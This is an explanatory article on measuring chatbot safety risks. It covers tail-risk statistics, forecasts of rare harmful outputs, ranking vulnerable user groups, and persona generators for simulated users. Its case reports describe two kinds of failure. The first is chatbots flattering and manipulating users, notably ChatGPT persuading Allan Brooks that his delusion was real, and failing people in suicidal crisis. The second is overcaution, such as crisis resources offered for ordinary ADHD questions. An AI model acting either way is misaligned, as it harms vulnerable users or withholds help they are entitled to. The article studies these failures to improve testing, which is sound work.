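Even if every tested user had a rate of zero, the developer could claim only that the mean of the worst 1% is at most 10%. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives more general limits of this kind, for both quantiles and tail means. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives tighter limits, but they rely partly on a large-sample approximation. No method can rule out a group too small to have appeared in the sample without an assumption about that group.

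### Noise in each user's rate

These calculations treat r(u) as known once the tester has picked a user. In practice, the tester has to estimate it by simulating that user's month of conversations repeatedly. One run per user is far too few. If a tester draws 299 users from a large population like the one in the example and simulates one month for each, the sample has a 95% chance of including someone from the worst 1%. But it also has a 54% chance of producing no failures, because nine in ten of those users have a failure rate of only 5%.

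More runs help, but they introduce a different error. Suppose the tester simulates 20 months for each of the 1,000 users. About 20 of the 990 ordinary users will have a failure in one of those months, so their rate will appear to be 5%. Together with the users who really are at high risk, about 26 users will show a rate of 5% or more. The apparent 99th percentile will then be 5%, 50 times the true value. The mean of the worst ten is less distorted in this example, at about 12%, and the overall mean is right on average.

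Frederic Lord worked on the same problem in the 1960s, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019). He wanted to recover the distribution of ability among many people who had each answered only a few test questions. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows how accurately this can be done. With t trials per person, the distribution of raw estimates has an error proportional to 1/√t. Given enough people, the best possible method has an error proportional to 1/t. To make the error ten times smaller, a tester needs 100 times as many runs per user with raw estimates, but only ten times as many with the better method. Because this error is an average over the whole population, a result can be accurate overall and still be badly wrong about the worst 1%.

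A simpler approach is to assume a shape for the distribution. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a flexible curve called a beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures, which allows for the noise in each count. In a simulation with 159 harmful requests whose true rates followed a beta distribution, the fit after 50 attempts at each request was almost as good as after 1,000. But the example population has three separate groups, so a beta curve would fit it poorly.

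### Forecasting from a small test

A tester who wants to know about the one-in-a-million user can't usually run 3 million tests. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to extrapolate from a much smaller number. They studied single queries instead of users. Each query x has some probability p(x) of producing a given harmful answer, and they define Q_p(n) as the level that one query in n reaches:

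P[p(x) ≥ Q_p(n)] = 1/n.

Q_p(100) is thus the 99th percentile, and Q_p(n) is roughly the highest probability one would expect in a deployment of n queries, which makes it a compromise between a quantile and a maximum.

The forecast starts by converting each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record floods and similar events, shows that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

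log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is Q_p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line passes through a score of −2.0 for the top 1% and −1.5 for the top 0.1%. These scores correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore a score of −0.5, or a probability of 19%, although no query in the test came close to 19%.

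To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, and compared forecasts from the test sets with the results in the deployment sets. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72%.

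This is impressive for such a small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would count as accurate even if the true figure were 20%. Also, all the queries for each substance came from one model given one set of instructions, so the test and deployment sets were as similar as a random split could make them.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine what happens when conditions are less favourable. The forecast requires the line to stay straight far beyond the test data, and it requires the test to include the kinds of query that will turn out worst. If a dangerous kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that a test of m queries misses it and a deployment of N includes it is

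(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If a kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000, there is a 91% chance that it is absent from a random test of 900 queries but appears in a deployment of 90,000. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the ordinary queries, and its forecast of deployment risk can be far too low.

They also tested the method on real WildChat messages that the dataset marks as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models at some deployment size. At the worst size for each model, the true figure was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Those tests used only 44 messages, and choosing the worst size for each model overstates the typical error. On several other measures, the forecasts were too high. To correct such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself until its worst scores fall closer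 to the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more efficient way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which makes sense when an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe product.

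### From queries to users

None of these experiments forecast failure rates for people with profiles and histories, and the method may not work as well for them. Users differ from one another far more than queries written to the same instructions do, so a test is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of user. In the example population, a test might include a dozen users with a failure rate of 5% and none with a rate of 60%. The ten highest rates would then all be close to 5%, and the line fitted to them would predict a worst case only slightly above 5% for any number of users.

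Measurement is also harder, because a user's rate has to be estimated from simulations, while one pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence. With 20 simulated months per user, the lowest observable rate above zero is 5%, and a rate of zero has no finite score. Some of the ten highest observed rates would come from users who were just unlucky, which would push the whole line upward. Finally, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, whereas a product's users change from month to month and their memories accumulate.

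Testers could check the method by simulating 10,000 users, using a random 500 of them to forecast the worst result among all 10,000, and comparing that forecast with the actual worst result. With 30 conversations a month and 20 simulated months per user, this would take 6 million conversations, or 60,000 dollars at one cent each. Even if the forecast were accurate, the finding would apply only to the kinds of users the testers had thought to simulate.

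## Choosing vulnerable and high-risk users to test first

Because a random sample consists mostly of people in little danger, testers usually begin with groups that seem likely to come to harm, such as teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. No budget can cover every such group, so testers need a way to rank them.

### A priority score

A simple score for each group g multiplies three quantities:

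priority = N_g · p_g · S_g.

N_g is exposure, the number of relevant conversations the group has in a month. It depends on the group's size and how much its members use the product. p_g is the failure rate per conversation, and S_g is the severity of a typical failure, with the mildest kind counted as 1. N_g × p_g is the expected number of failures, so the score is an estimate of total harm.

The table shows three invented user groups for an assistant with a million users. Each of the last three columns uses a different set of severity weights, listed in the same order as the rows.

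| Group | Users | Relevant conversations each | Failure rate | Failures per month | Score with weights 1, 3, 10 | Score with weights 1, 10, 100 | Score with weights 1, 30, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in debt asking about money | 50,000 | 4 | 5% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People recovering from an eating disorder | 5,000 | 10 | 4% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
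| People planning suicide | 1,500 | 5 | 2% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

With the flattest weights, people in debt come first and people planning suicide come last, and the steepest weights reverse the order. Nobody can say exactly how many bad decisions about debt are as bad as one death, but the tester can calculate where the order changes. People planning suicide move ahead of people in debt once a failure in their group counts as more than 67 times as bad (10,000 divided by 150). Most people would probably accept that ratio, so the tester can put people planning suicide ahead of people in debt without agreeing on an exact weight. It is harder to order people planning suicide and people with eating disorders, because their order changes at a ratio of about 13 and eating disorders can also kill.

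### Where the inputs come from

Exposure can be estimated from usage data, such as OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Data on age are less reliable than they look. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents. Over seven days and about 1,000 prompts, ChatGPT never moved these accounts to its teenage settings, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged their stated age. Counting teenagers by account type will therefore miss those registered as adults.

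Failure rates come from pilot tests, which are usually small. If 50 pilot conversations produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. The tester should use that upper limit to calculate the group's score, because a rate of zero would remove the group from the list however severe the harm.

Testers mostly ask clinicians and other professionals to judge severity, and these experts don't always agree. *Safe for Whom?* asked ten professionals per topic to rank 14 facts about a client by their relevance to safe advice. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. Agreement on severity could be better or worse than agreement on relevance, but a tester should hesitate to rely on a single clinician. The same study rates harms from 1 (essentially none) to 7 (death or ruin), which works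 for sorting answers, but multiplying by those numbers would treat a death as only seven times as bad as essentially no harm.

Incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that no clinician has seen yet. The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a college student's allegation that ChatGPT convinced him he was a prophet. The entry is based on claims in a lawsuit, and an AI system wrote the summary. Even an accurate report would not show how many people had similar conversations without being harmed, so testers can use such reports to identify groups to test first, but not to estimate how often a model fails with those groups.

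These errors multiply. If each of the three inputs is typically wrong by a factor of three, independently of the others, the score is typically wrong by a factor of almost seven. The scores in the middle column of the table run from 10,000 to 20,000, so they differ by at most a factor of two and can't be used to order the groups. It makes more sense to sort groups into a few broad tiers than to rank them one by one.

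### Judging answers with the user in mind

A pilot test can also give the wrong failure rates because the judge knows nothing about the user. Manon Kempermann and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Safe for Whom?* (IASEAI 2026 proceedings). They prepared 48 questions about health and money without personal details. Professionals in those fields, recruited online, invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as low income combined with chronic illness and isolation. Three models answered the questions. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client.

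| What the judge knew | Advice on money | Advice on health |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.6–5.0 | 5.0–5.1 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5.4–5.8 | 5.1–5.4 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | 4.4–4.9 | 4.0–4.5 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 2.9–3.2 | 2.8–3.0 |

(Each range covers the average scores of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

For highly vulnerable users, the scores fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers were the same. In one case, a user asks how to lose weight without a gym, and the model suggests weighing oneself once or twice a week and eating a bit less. This is ordinary advice, but the profile describes a 17-year-old who has only recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer includes advice for people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the very end. A judge without profiles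 would have given all three groups the same score, so the tester could not have told which group the models were failing.

The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less so. The judge's instructions said that highly vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggested, and that those with low vulnerability may score a point higher. So up to about half of the two-point drop could come from the instructions. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check the judge's scores against those of human experts.

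Their second experiment tested whether the problem goes away when users describe themselves. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question, choosing either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were very similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for money, and the choice of list made no significant difference. With the five most relevant facts, the gap between the two judgements for highly vulnerable users shrank from about 1.8 points to 0.8 for money, and from about 2.2 to 1.4 for health.

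Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure does not close the gap. However, the judge could still take a point off because a user was vulnerable, so some gap could remain even if the answer were perfect. The remaining gap for money is smaller than one point, while the gap for health is larger and so is better evidence for their conclusion. The disclosed facts also came from a survey and were presented in a neat introduction, whereas someone in distress may say much less.

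### Testing how the user reacts

Two people with the same profile may react differently when a chatbot refuses a request. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about crises, medical advice and attachment to the chatbot. In each one, a simulated teenager talked to the chatbot up to a turning point, such as a refusal. The testers then copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. The teenager might accept the refusal, rephrase the request, or apply emotional pressure. Other copies varied how much the teenager disclosed and whether they accepted an offer of outside help. This produced 983 variants. Running them on 18 chatbot interfaces, with and without an added instruction about teenage users, gave 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each.

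When the teenager pushed back, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing a mental illness and 9.7 for advice on medication. More than 80% of the chatbots got worse at keeping these limits. The added instruction, which told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Even with it, pushback raised failures on mental health diagnosis by 9.9 points, and the rate of failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

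Refusing help had an even larger effect on one criterion, discouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot. When the teenager turned down outside support, failures on this criterion rose by 17.6 points without the instruction and by only 1.6 with it. Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before replying, and when this reasoning identified a risk but skipped a required step, it almost always cited the teenager's refusal. "Teenagers in distress" is therefore too broad an entry for a priority list, which should have a separate entry for those who refuse help.

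Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine branches, so the 43.3% is not a failure rate per branch. Nine independent branches that each failed 6% of the time would also give about 43%. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, the failure rates across all criteria were 19.9% for accepting and 23.7% for declining. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had limited agreement with clinicians on whether a relevant response was good enough, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The matched comparisons are probably more reliable than the overall rates, since many of the judge's errors would affect both branches.

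### How the order changes with the product

Priorities that suit one product may be wrong for another. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, the October 2026 test with the elderly widow, covered 960 conversations between chatbots and six simulated people who were thinking about or planning suicide. Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, averaged 15.1 warning signs per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots.

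Which stage of crisis produced worse results depended on the product. The share of conversations with at least five warning signs fell from 23.3% at the thinking stage to 10.0% at the planning stage for GPT-5.5, but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3. With 60 conversations per stage, GPT-5.5's improvement could just about be due to chance, but Grok's decline could not. A tester who used GPT-5.5's results to decide which stage to test first on Grok would have chosen the wrong one.

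The combination that produced the most warning signs in the test, 33.4 per conversation, was a simulated older widow planning suicide and a Character.AI character called Bully Cheerleader. Public concern about companion apps has centred on teenagers, so a list of test users based on news reports would probably have ranked her low. Her results are weak evidence about older people in general, though, because her bereavement or way of writing may matter more than her age.

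Teenagers are already on every priority list, and the Youth AI Safety Institute ran over 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT provided one for 77% of them before the launch and 74% after, below the required 95% both times. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but encouragement to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused these changes.

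The Institute gives severe harms much more weight than minor ones. ChatGPT completed homework in all 80 runs where it had first suggested a tutoring mode, but the worst ratings came from crisis support, because a product automatically gets the lowest safety rating if it fails to detect a "Red Line" harm, such as suicide.

Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, and the linked parent accounts received no alerts. The rest of the testing produced four alerts, all from accounts with weeks of such conversations. The Institute infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of a single conversation. That is plausible, but OpenAI told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. According to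 Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Media Rates ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk"* (2026), OpenAI also disputes the findings more broadly, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

### People nobody flagged

The main objection to a priority list is that it contains only the groups someone thought of. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, may be an example. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and over the next three weeks it persuaded him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether he was delusional, and it told him he was not. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit says that he had no earlier mental illness and had used ChatGPT for nearly two years without trouble.

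A list based on diagnoses would have missed Brooks, though there were other signs that he was vulnerable. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he had used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist after his marriage ended in 2022, and the complaint accuses ChatGPT of preying on his "vulnerabilities". But many people are separated or talk to a chatbot about their feelings, and a list that included all of them would be too broad to set priorities. The clearer signs, such as spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and smoking cannabis compulsively, appeared only after the delusion had begun.

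Those signs belong to his history. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. OpenAI had also changed the product a month earlier by expanding ChatGPT's memory of past chats. So Brooks's case illustrates the objection if the list contains only kinds of people. A list that also included histories, such as a long conversation in which the assistant keeps praising a user's grand theory, could have covered him.

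Other lawsuits involve people with and without a known history of mental illness. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) describes a man with no previous diagnosis whose suit says he spent over 60 days in hospital. Futurism's *Reality Break* describes a plaintiff who had managed a mental illness for years. An ordinary priority list would have included people like him. The lawsuits can't show which kind of case is more common, partly because a plaintiff with no earlier illness may find it easier to blame the product.

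The usual reply is to reserve part of the sample for users drawn at random from the whole reference population. Suppose a tester draws 400 of 2,000 simulated users this way. If 1 in 200 people belongs to a vulnerable group that nobody has thought of, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But if such a person encounters a failure in only 5% of simulated months, the chance of seeing a failure in one month of testing is about 10%. For a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 people, the chance of including even one is 4%. A random share can therefore reveal large gaps in the list of vulnerable groups but will rarely include someone as unusual as Brooks. It also has to come from real usage data, because testers who invent "random" users will tend to leave out the same people again.

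Testers also have to update the list as evidence comes in. When a simulation with a randomly chosen user produces a failure, the tester can vary one feature at a time to see which ones contribute to it. In a case like Brooks's, the tester could switch off memory, remove the earlier emotional conversations or replace mathematics with another subject. If the failure recurs in fresh simulations with a particular feature, the tester adds that feature to the list. Testers should also revise the list after new incident reports and major product changes.

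### Avoiding stereotypes

Priority groups can easily become stereotypes. Kempermann and colleagues print two of their 24 high-vulnerability profiles in full, and both describe African Americans with little money, though two profiles are weak evidence about the other 22. Ethnicity plays no part in either explanation of the harm, which comes from a history of anorexia in one profile and credit card debt in the other. The judge was also asked to consider what additional vulnerabilities a user's identity might create, so a judge could lower a score based on ethnicity alone.

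Such a test can do harm if a developer acts on it. An assistant that treats everyone in a group as fragile may refuse ordinary requests or keep recommending therapy. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a similar problem with ADHD: ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about the condition, although the experts thought none of the prompts called for them.

Testers can reduce this risk by defining groups by the circumstance that makes an answer dangerous, such as unpaid debt, and then varying ethnicity, sex and religion independently. They should also include people from the same backgrounds who are not at risk, to check whether the assistant is overcautious with them.

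### Failure rates in a priority sample

The failure rate in a priority sample is not the failure rate across all users. If a tester divides the test conversations equally among the three groups in the first table, 3.7% of the conversations will fail. Suppose the million users have 20 million conversations a month in total, and 1 in 10,000 conversations outside those groups fails. The failure rate for the whole product is then 0.07%, about one-fiftieth of the rate in the sample.

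The same applies within a group. Clinicians wrote the SAFE-Teen scenarios to be difficult, so the rates don't show how often chatbots fail teenagers, or even teenagers in distress. The tester has to reweight the results from a priority sample to get a population rate. The random share needs no reweighting, but its estimate is rough because 400 random users with 20 conversations each would produce only about six failures.

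## Generating test users with language models

A priority list has entries such as "teenagers who refuse help", but a test needs specific users, each with an age, a way of writing and a reason to open the app. Testers can write a few dozen of these by hand, but to get hundreds or thousands they use a *persona generator*, a program that produces descriptions of fictional users, usually with a language model.

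### From traits to a simulated user

The tester first chooses the traits, and the program draws a value for each. Drawing every trait separately would produce people such as a 19-year-old retired surgeon, so good generators let each draw depend on earlier ones. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, write the probability of a complete profile x as

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), multiplied over all traits i,

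where the parents of a trait are the traits that influence it. To draw a person's level of English, for example, their program starts from the share of each level in the whole population. It then adjusts those shares for the person's first language and region, and sets impossible values to zero. Someone whose first language is English can't have no English, but can have only basic English, so that unusual person stays in.

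Next, a language model turns the list of values, which some researchers call a skeleton, into a description with habits and a life story. The tester then prompts a model to play that person in a conversation with the assistant. The tester also has to reject profiles that make no sense. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, drew 2,000 combinations of 26 traits and discarded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent. However, a tester who rejects whatever looks odd will also remove rare but real people, such as a 15-year-old with a child.

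### Matching frequencies or covering the range

A set of test users can match how often traits occur in a real population, or cover every kind of possible user, including the rare ones. Suppose a tester can run tests with only 20 users and cares about two traits, being under 18 and being in a mental health crisis.

| Kind of user | Share of real users | Failure rate | Number in a frequency-matched set | Number in a wide-ranging set |
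|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, not in crisis | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 5 |
| Teenager, not in crisis | 8% | 0.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Adult in crisis | 1.8% | 5% | 0 | 5 |
| Teenager in crisis | 0.2% | 20% | 0 | 5 |

The true failure rate is 0.26%. With enough conversations per user, the frequency-matched set gives 0.14%, which is roughly right, but it contains nobody in crisis. A random sample would need about 1,500 users for a 95% chance of including at least one teenager in crisis. The wide-ranging set has five such teenagers, but its unweighted average failure rate is 6.4%, about 25 times too high. The tester can reweight that set to get 0.26% if the four shares are known, but for most combinations of traits nobody knows the shares.

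### Evolving a better generator

In *Persona Generators*, a Google DeepMind study, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) tried to generate a wide range of personas, reasoning that unusual users often cause the critical failures. They improved the generator's code, rather than individual personas, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best versions are kept.

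In each round, a candidate generator receives a context, such as elderly people in a Japanese village in 2010, and usually two or three traits, such as attachment to tradition. It writes 25 personas, first deciding where each one stands on each trait and then filling in the details. The language model Gemma 3 27B plays each persona and answers a questionnaire. The persona's average score on each trait becomes one coordinate of a point. AlphaEvolve measures how well the 25 points spread out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro edits the generator's code after seeing some of the personas and their scores. Ten groups of programs evolved separately for 500 rounds, and copies from the best groups occasionally replaced the worst.

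Paglieri and colleagues measured the spread in six ways:

- the share of the space that lies close to at least one persona
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas
- the average distance between personas
- the distance between the two closest personas
- the size of the largest gap
- the divergence from an ideal, even spread.

A generator could score well on a single measure without covering the space well. For instance, a few extreme personas in the corners would enclose a large volume but leave the middle empty.

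The four baselines were random draws from Nemotron Personas, a public collection based on US demographic statistics; a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten for diversity; an older generator that invents formative memories; and names with no description. The best evolved generator covered 82% of the space on ten contexts not used in the evolution, including the Salem witch trials and climate anxiety in coastal Australia. The baselines covered 44% to 73% on the same contexts.

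Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality test. The evolved personas covered 63% of the range of human answers, against 54% for Claude's generator and 52% for Nemotron. A separate group of real people covered 91%. The evolved personas also came closest to the frequencies of the human answers, although matching them was not a goal of the evolution. This is probably because simulated people cluster so tightly around agreeable, conventional answers that spreading them out improves both range and frequencies. Covering the range and matching the frequencies may therefore conflict less in practice than in the table above, at least until the clustering is gone.

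The personality test was one of four examples from which Gemini wrote the training questionnaires, so it was more familiar than it sounds. In a more practical trial, personas reacted to an AI relocation assistant's plan for moving to London. The evolved personas exposed 79% of the problems that any method found, such as deposits falling due before the first salary. Claude's generator exposed 74% and Nemotron 54%. In a similar trial with a food delivery app, the evolved personas' lead over Claude's generator was within the margin of error. Neither trial counted problems that every method missed.

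Three language models judged 93% to 99% of the evolved personas realistic, but no human panel checked them. The generator varies the personas only along the traits it is given. If nobody thinks to include "becomes absorbed in a grand theory" as a trait, it would produce a user like Allan Brooks only by chance.

### The people that models invent by default

When a tester leaves some of a user's traits open, the language model fills them in. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) tested what models fill in. It gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B 826 sets of answers to a 24-question personality test. For each set, the models had to imagine the person who gave the answers and state eight traits, including age, race, religion and politics. Each model went through all 826 sets ten times.

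The generated people were 28 to 32 years old on average, mostly lived in big American cities and typically had jobs that require a good education. Of the people GPT-4o generated, 99% were white. Claude's were the most varied, with 62% white and 35% Asian. No model produced any Muslims or Jews. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude generated centrists and progressives but almost no conservatives, while a third or more of the people from the two Llama models were conservative. Llama 3.2 3B produced only white heterosexual men.

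Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a scale associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 99% with Claude, but hardly moved with the other three models. They know of no research that links psychoticism to being LGBTQ+. A tester who asked GPT-4o or Claude for hostile users could get a set made up almost entirely of LGBTQ+ people, and then couldn't tell whether the assistant was reacting to their hostility or their identity.

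The five models date from 2024 or earlier. The 826 sets of answers came from GPT-4o playing Spanish students, so there is no correct demographic mix to compare the results with, but no real population has a mix like Llama's. The obvious remedy is to draw demographic traits from data before a language model writes anything.

### Public persona collections

Several collections of generated users are public. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron sets, and the American one is based on Census Bureau statistics, according to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026). The Korean one has a million records. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared its mix of sex, age and province with the official population register for April 2026. The share of any group defined by these three traits was off by at most 1.81 percentage points. That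 is accurate enough for many surveys, but a group that makes up 0.2% of the population could be missing entirely and still fall within that margin. Nvidia also doesn't identify the statistical tables it used, treats some traits as independent for lack of data, and includes nobody under 19.

The MatrAIx collection is far larger, with 8.3 billion records and 1,290 possible traits. Its trait probabilities draw on sources such as United Nations population figures, World Bank indicators and international values surveys. Li and colleagues released about a million records, of which 400,000 are synthetic and the rest come from real people's biographies, reviews and survey answers. Over half of these people have a Wikipedia biography, and nearly a fifth answered a survey of software developers. To offset this skew, Li and colleagues chose the synthetic records so that the whole set roughly matches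 published figures for age, region, gender, and urban or rural residence, but they did not do this for the other 1,286 traits.

A census doesn't record who is skipping meals or planning suicide, so these collections are weakest on the traits that matter most for safety. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) might fill this gap by building personas from the findings of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects, for under 50 cents per task. *Synthia* (2025) uses social media posts, which at least show how people write.

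### Many descriptions, few behaviours

Models usually follow a single instruction about a persona. In a test by Li and colleagues, simulated users correctly showed or withheld an assigned behaviour in 366 of 400 trials. Models do worse when many traits have to shape behaviour together. Xiao and colleagues used eight models to give 1,144 personas a personality test. One model trained for role-play chose the middle answer 84% of the time. Others exaggerated, so that personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, when a difference of two counts as huge among real people. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely widened the range of answers. Xiao and colleagues tested no GPT, Claude or Gemini model, but *What Would GPT Click* (2026) also found little variety when it tested where people first click on a page. A whole set of simulated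 personas chose an average of only 1.16 different options.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) attributes the sameness of simulated users to training that rewards common ways of speaking and suppresses marginal ones. Further training as a helpful assistant probably makes the problem worse, since it teaches models to be agreeable. Longer descriptions may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding detail made personas behave more alike, and that personas with only an age and a gender gave better predictions than elaborate customer profiles. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that the visible signs of a strong persona fade as a long conversation goes on.

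Personas still produce more variety than no personas. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), three models each wrote 3,000 harmful comments on Reddit threads. In the main setting, each persona combined an invented user profile with a trolling strategy. Personas increased GPT-4o's vocabulary from 4,707 to 6,902 words, and all three models spread their comments more evenly over types of harm. Some of that spread must come from the strategies, which told the model what kind of harm to write, but profiles alone also widened the range of GPT-4o's comments.

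A set of persona descriptions will look varied even if the simulated users all behave alike, so testers have to compare the conversations themselves. They can run each persona several times and convert its messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. If runs of the same persona differ as much as runs of different personas, the descriptions are having no effect. Xiao and colleagues did something similar with written self-introductions. For the model that wrote the most complex texts, differences between personas explained only 17% of the variation in language, and the rest was noise.

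*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people. In its experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models, and GPT-4o then played each person in the same experiment. The simulated users resembled one another far more than the real ones did. The gap was widest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which is a problem for safety testing. On scales from 1 to 10, simulated users scored 2.3 for natural writing, against 7.3 for people. They also flattered the assistant more (3.4 against 1.2) and disclosed more about themselves (3.9 against 2.5).

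The assistants also behaved differently with simulated users. In the real conversations, when either side became more flattering, the other tended to become slightly more flattering at the next turn. When a simulated user became more flattering, the assistant became less so. A tester who used simulated users to look for gradually escalating mutual flattery might never see it.

### Finding failures, comparing models and estimating rates

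Simulated users from one model share its errors, so they aren't independent, and adding more of them doesn't average those errors out. Suppose half of the people in a crisis hide it, and an assistant fails 10% of those who hide it and 2% of those who don't. The true failure rate is 6%. If every simulated user discloses the crisis, the test will give a failure rate of about 2% whether it has 1,000 users or 100,000. The larger test only narrows the margin of error, from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09. Having several models play the users helps, but only where their errors differ.

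Simulated users are most useful for finding failures. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in reply to messages a real person could plausibly send, that is a failure even if a model wrote the messages. For this purpose, a wide-ranging set of simulated users is better than a representative one.

Simulated users can also help compare models, because many errors in the simulation affect all the models being compared. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did. But they predicted individuals poorly, picking the same favourite as the person they were imitating in 32% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Four models are too few to establish that simulated users rank models reliably, and the ranking measured what people liked, which may differ from what was safe for them. A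 tester should at least repeat a comparison with another model playing the users, and distrust a result that changes.

Simulated users alone cannot establish a population failure rate. The tester also needs each group's real share of users, and evidence that the assistant fails simulated members of each group about as often as real ones. Better census data helps only with the shares. Song and Hong point out that an estimate can be biased even when the demographic mix is exact, if the simulated people in a group respond differently from the real ones. Testers need conversations with real people to check for this difference.

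## Combinations of traits and how to measure coverage

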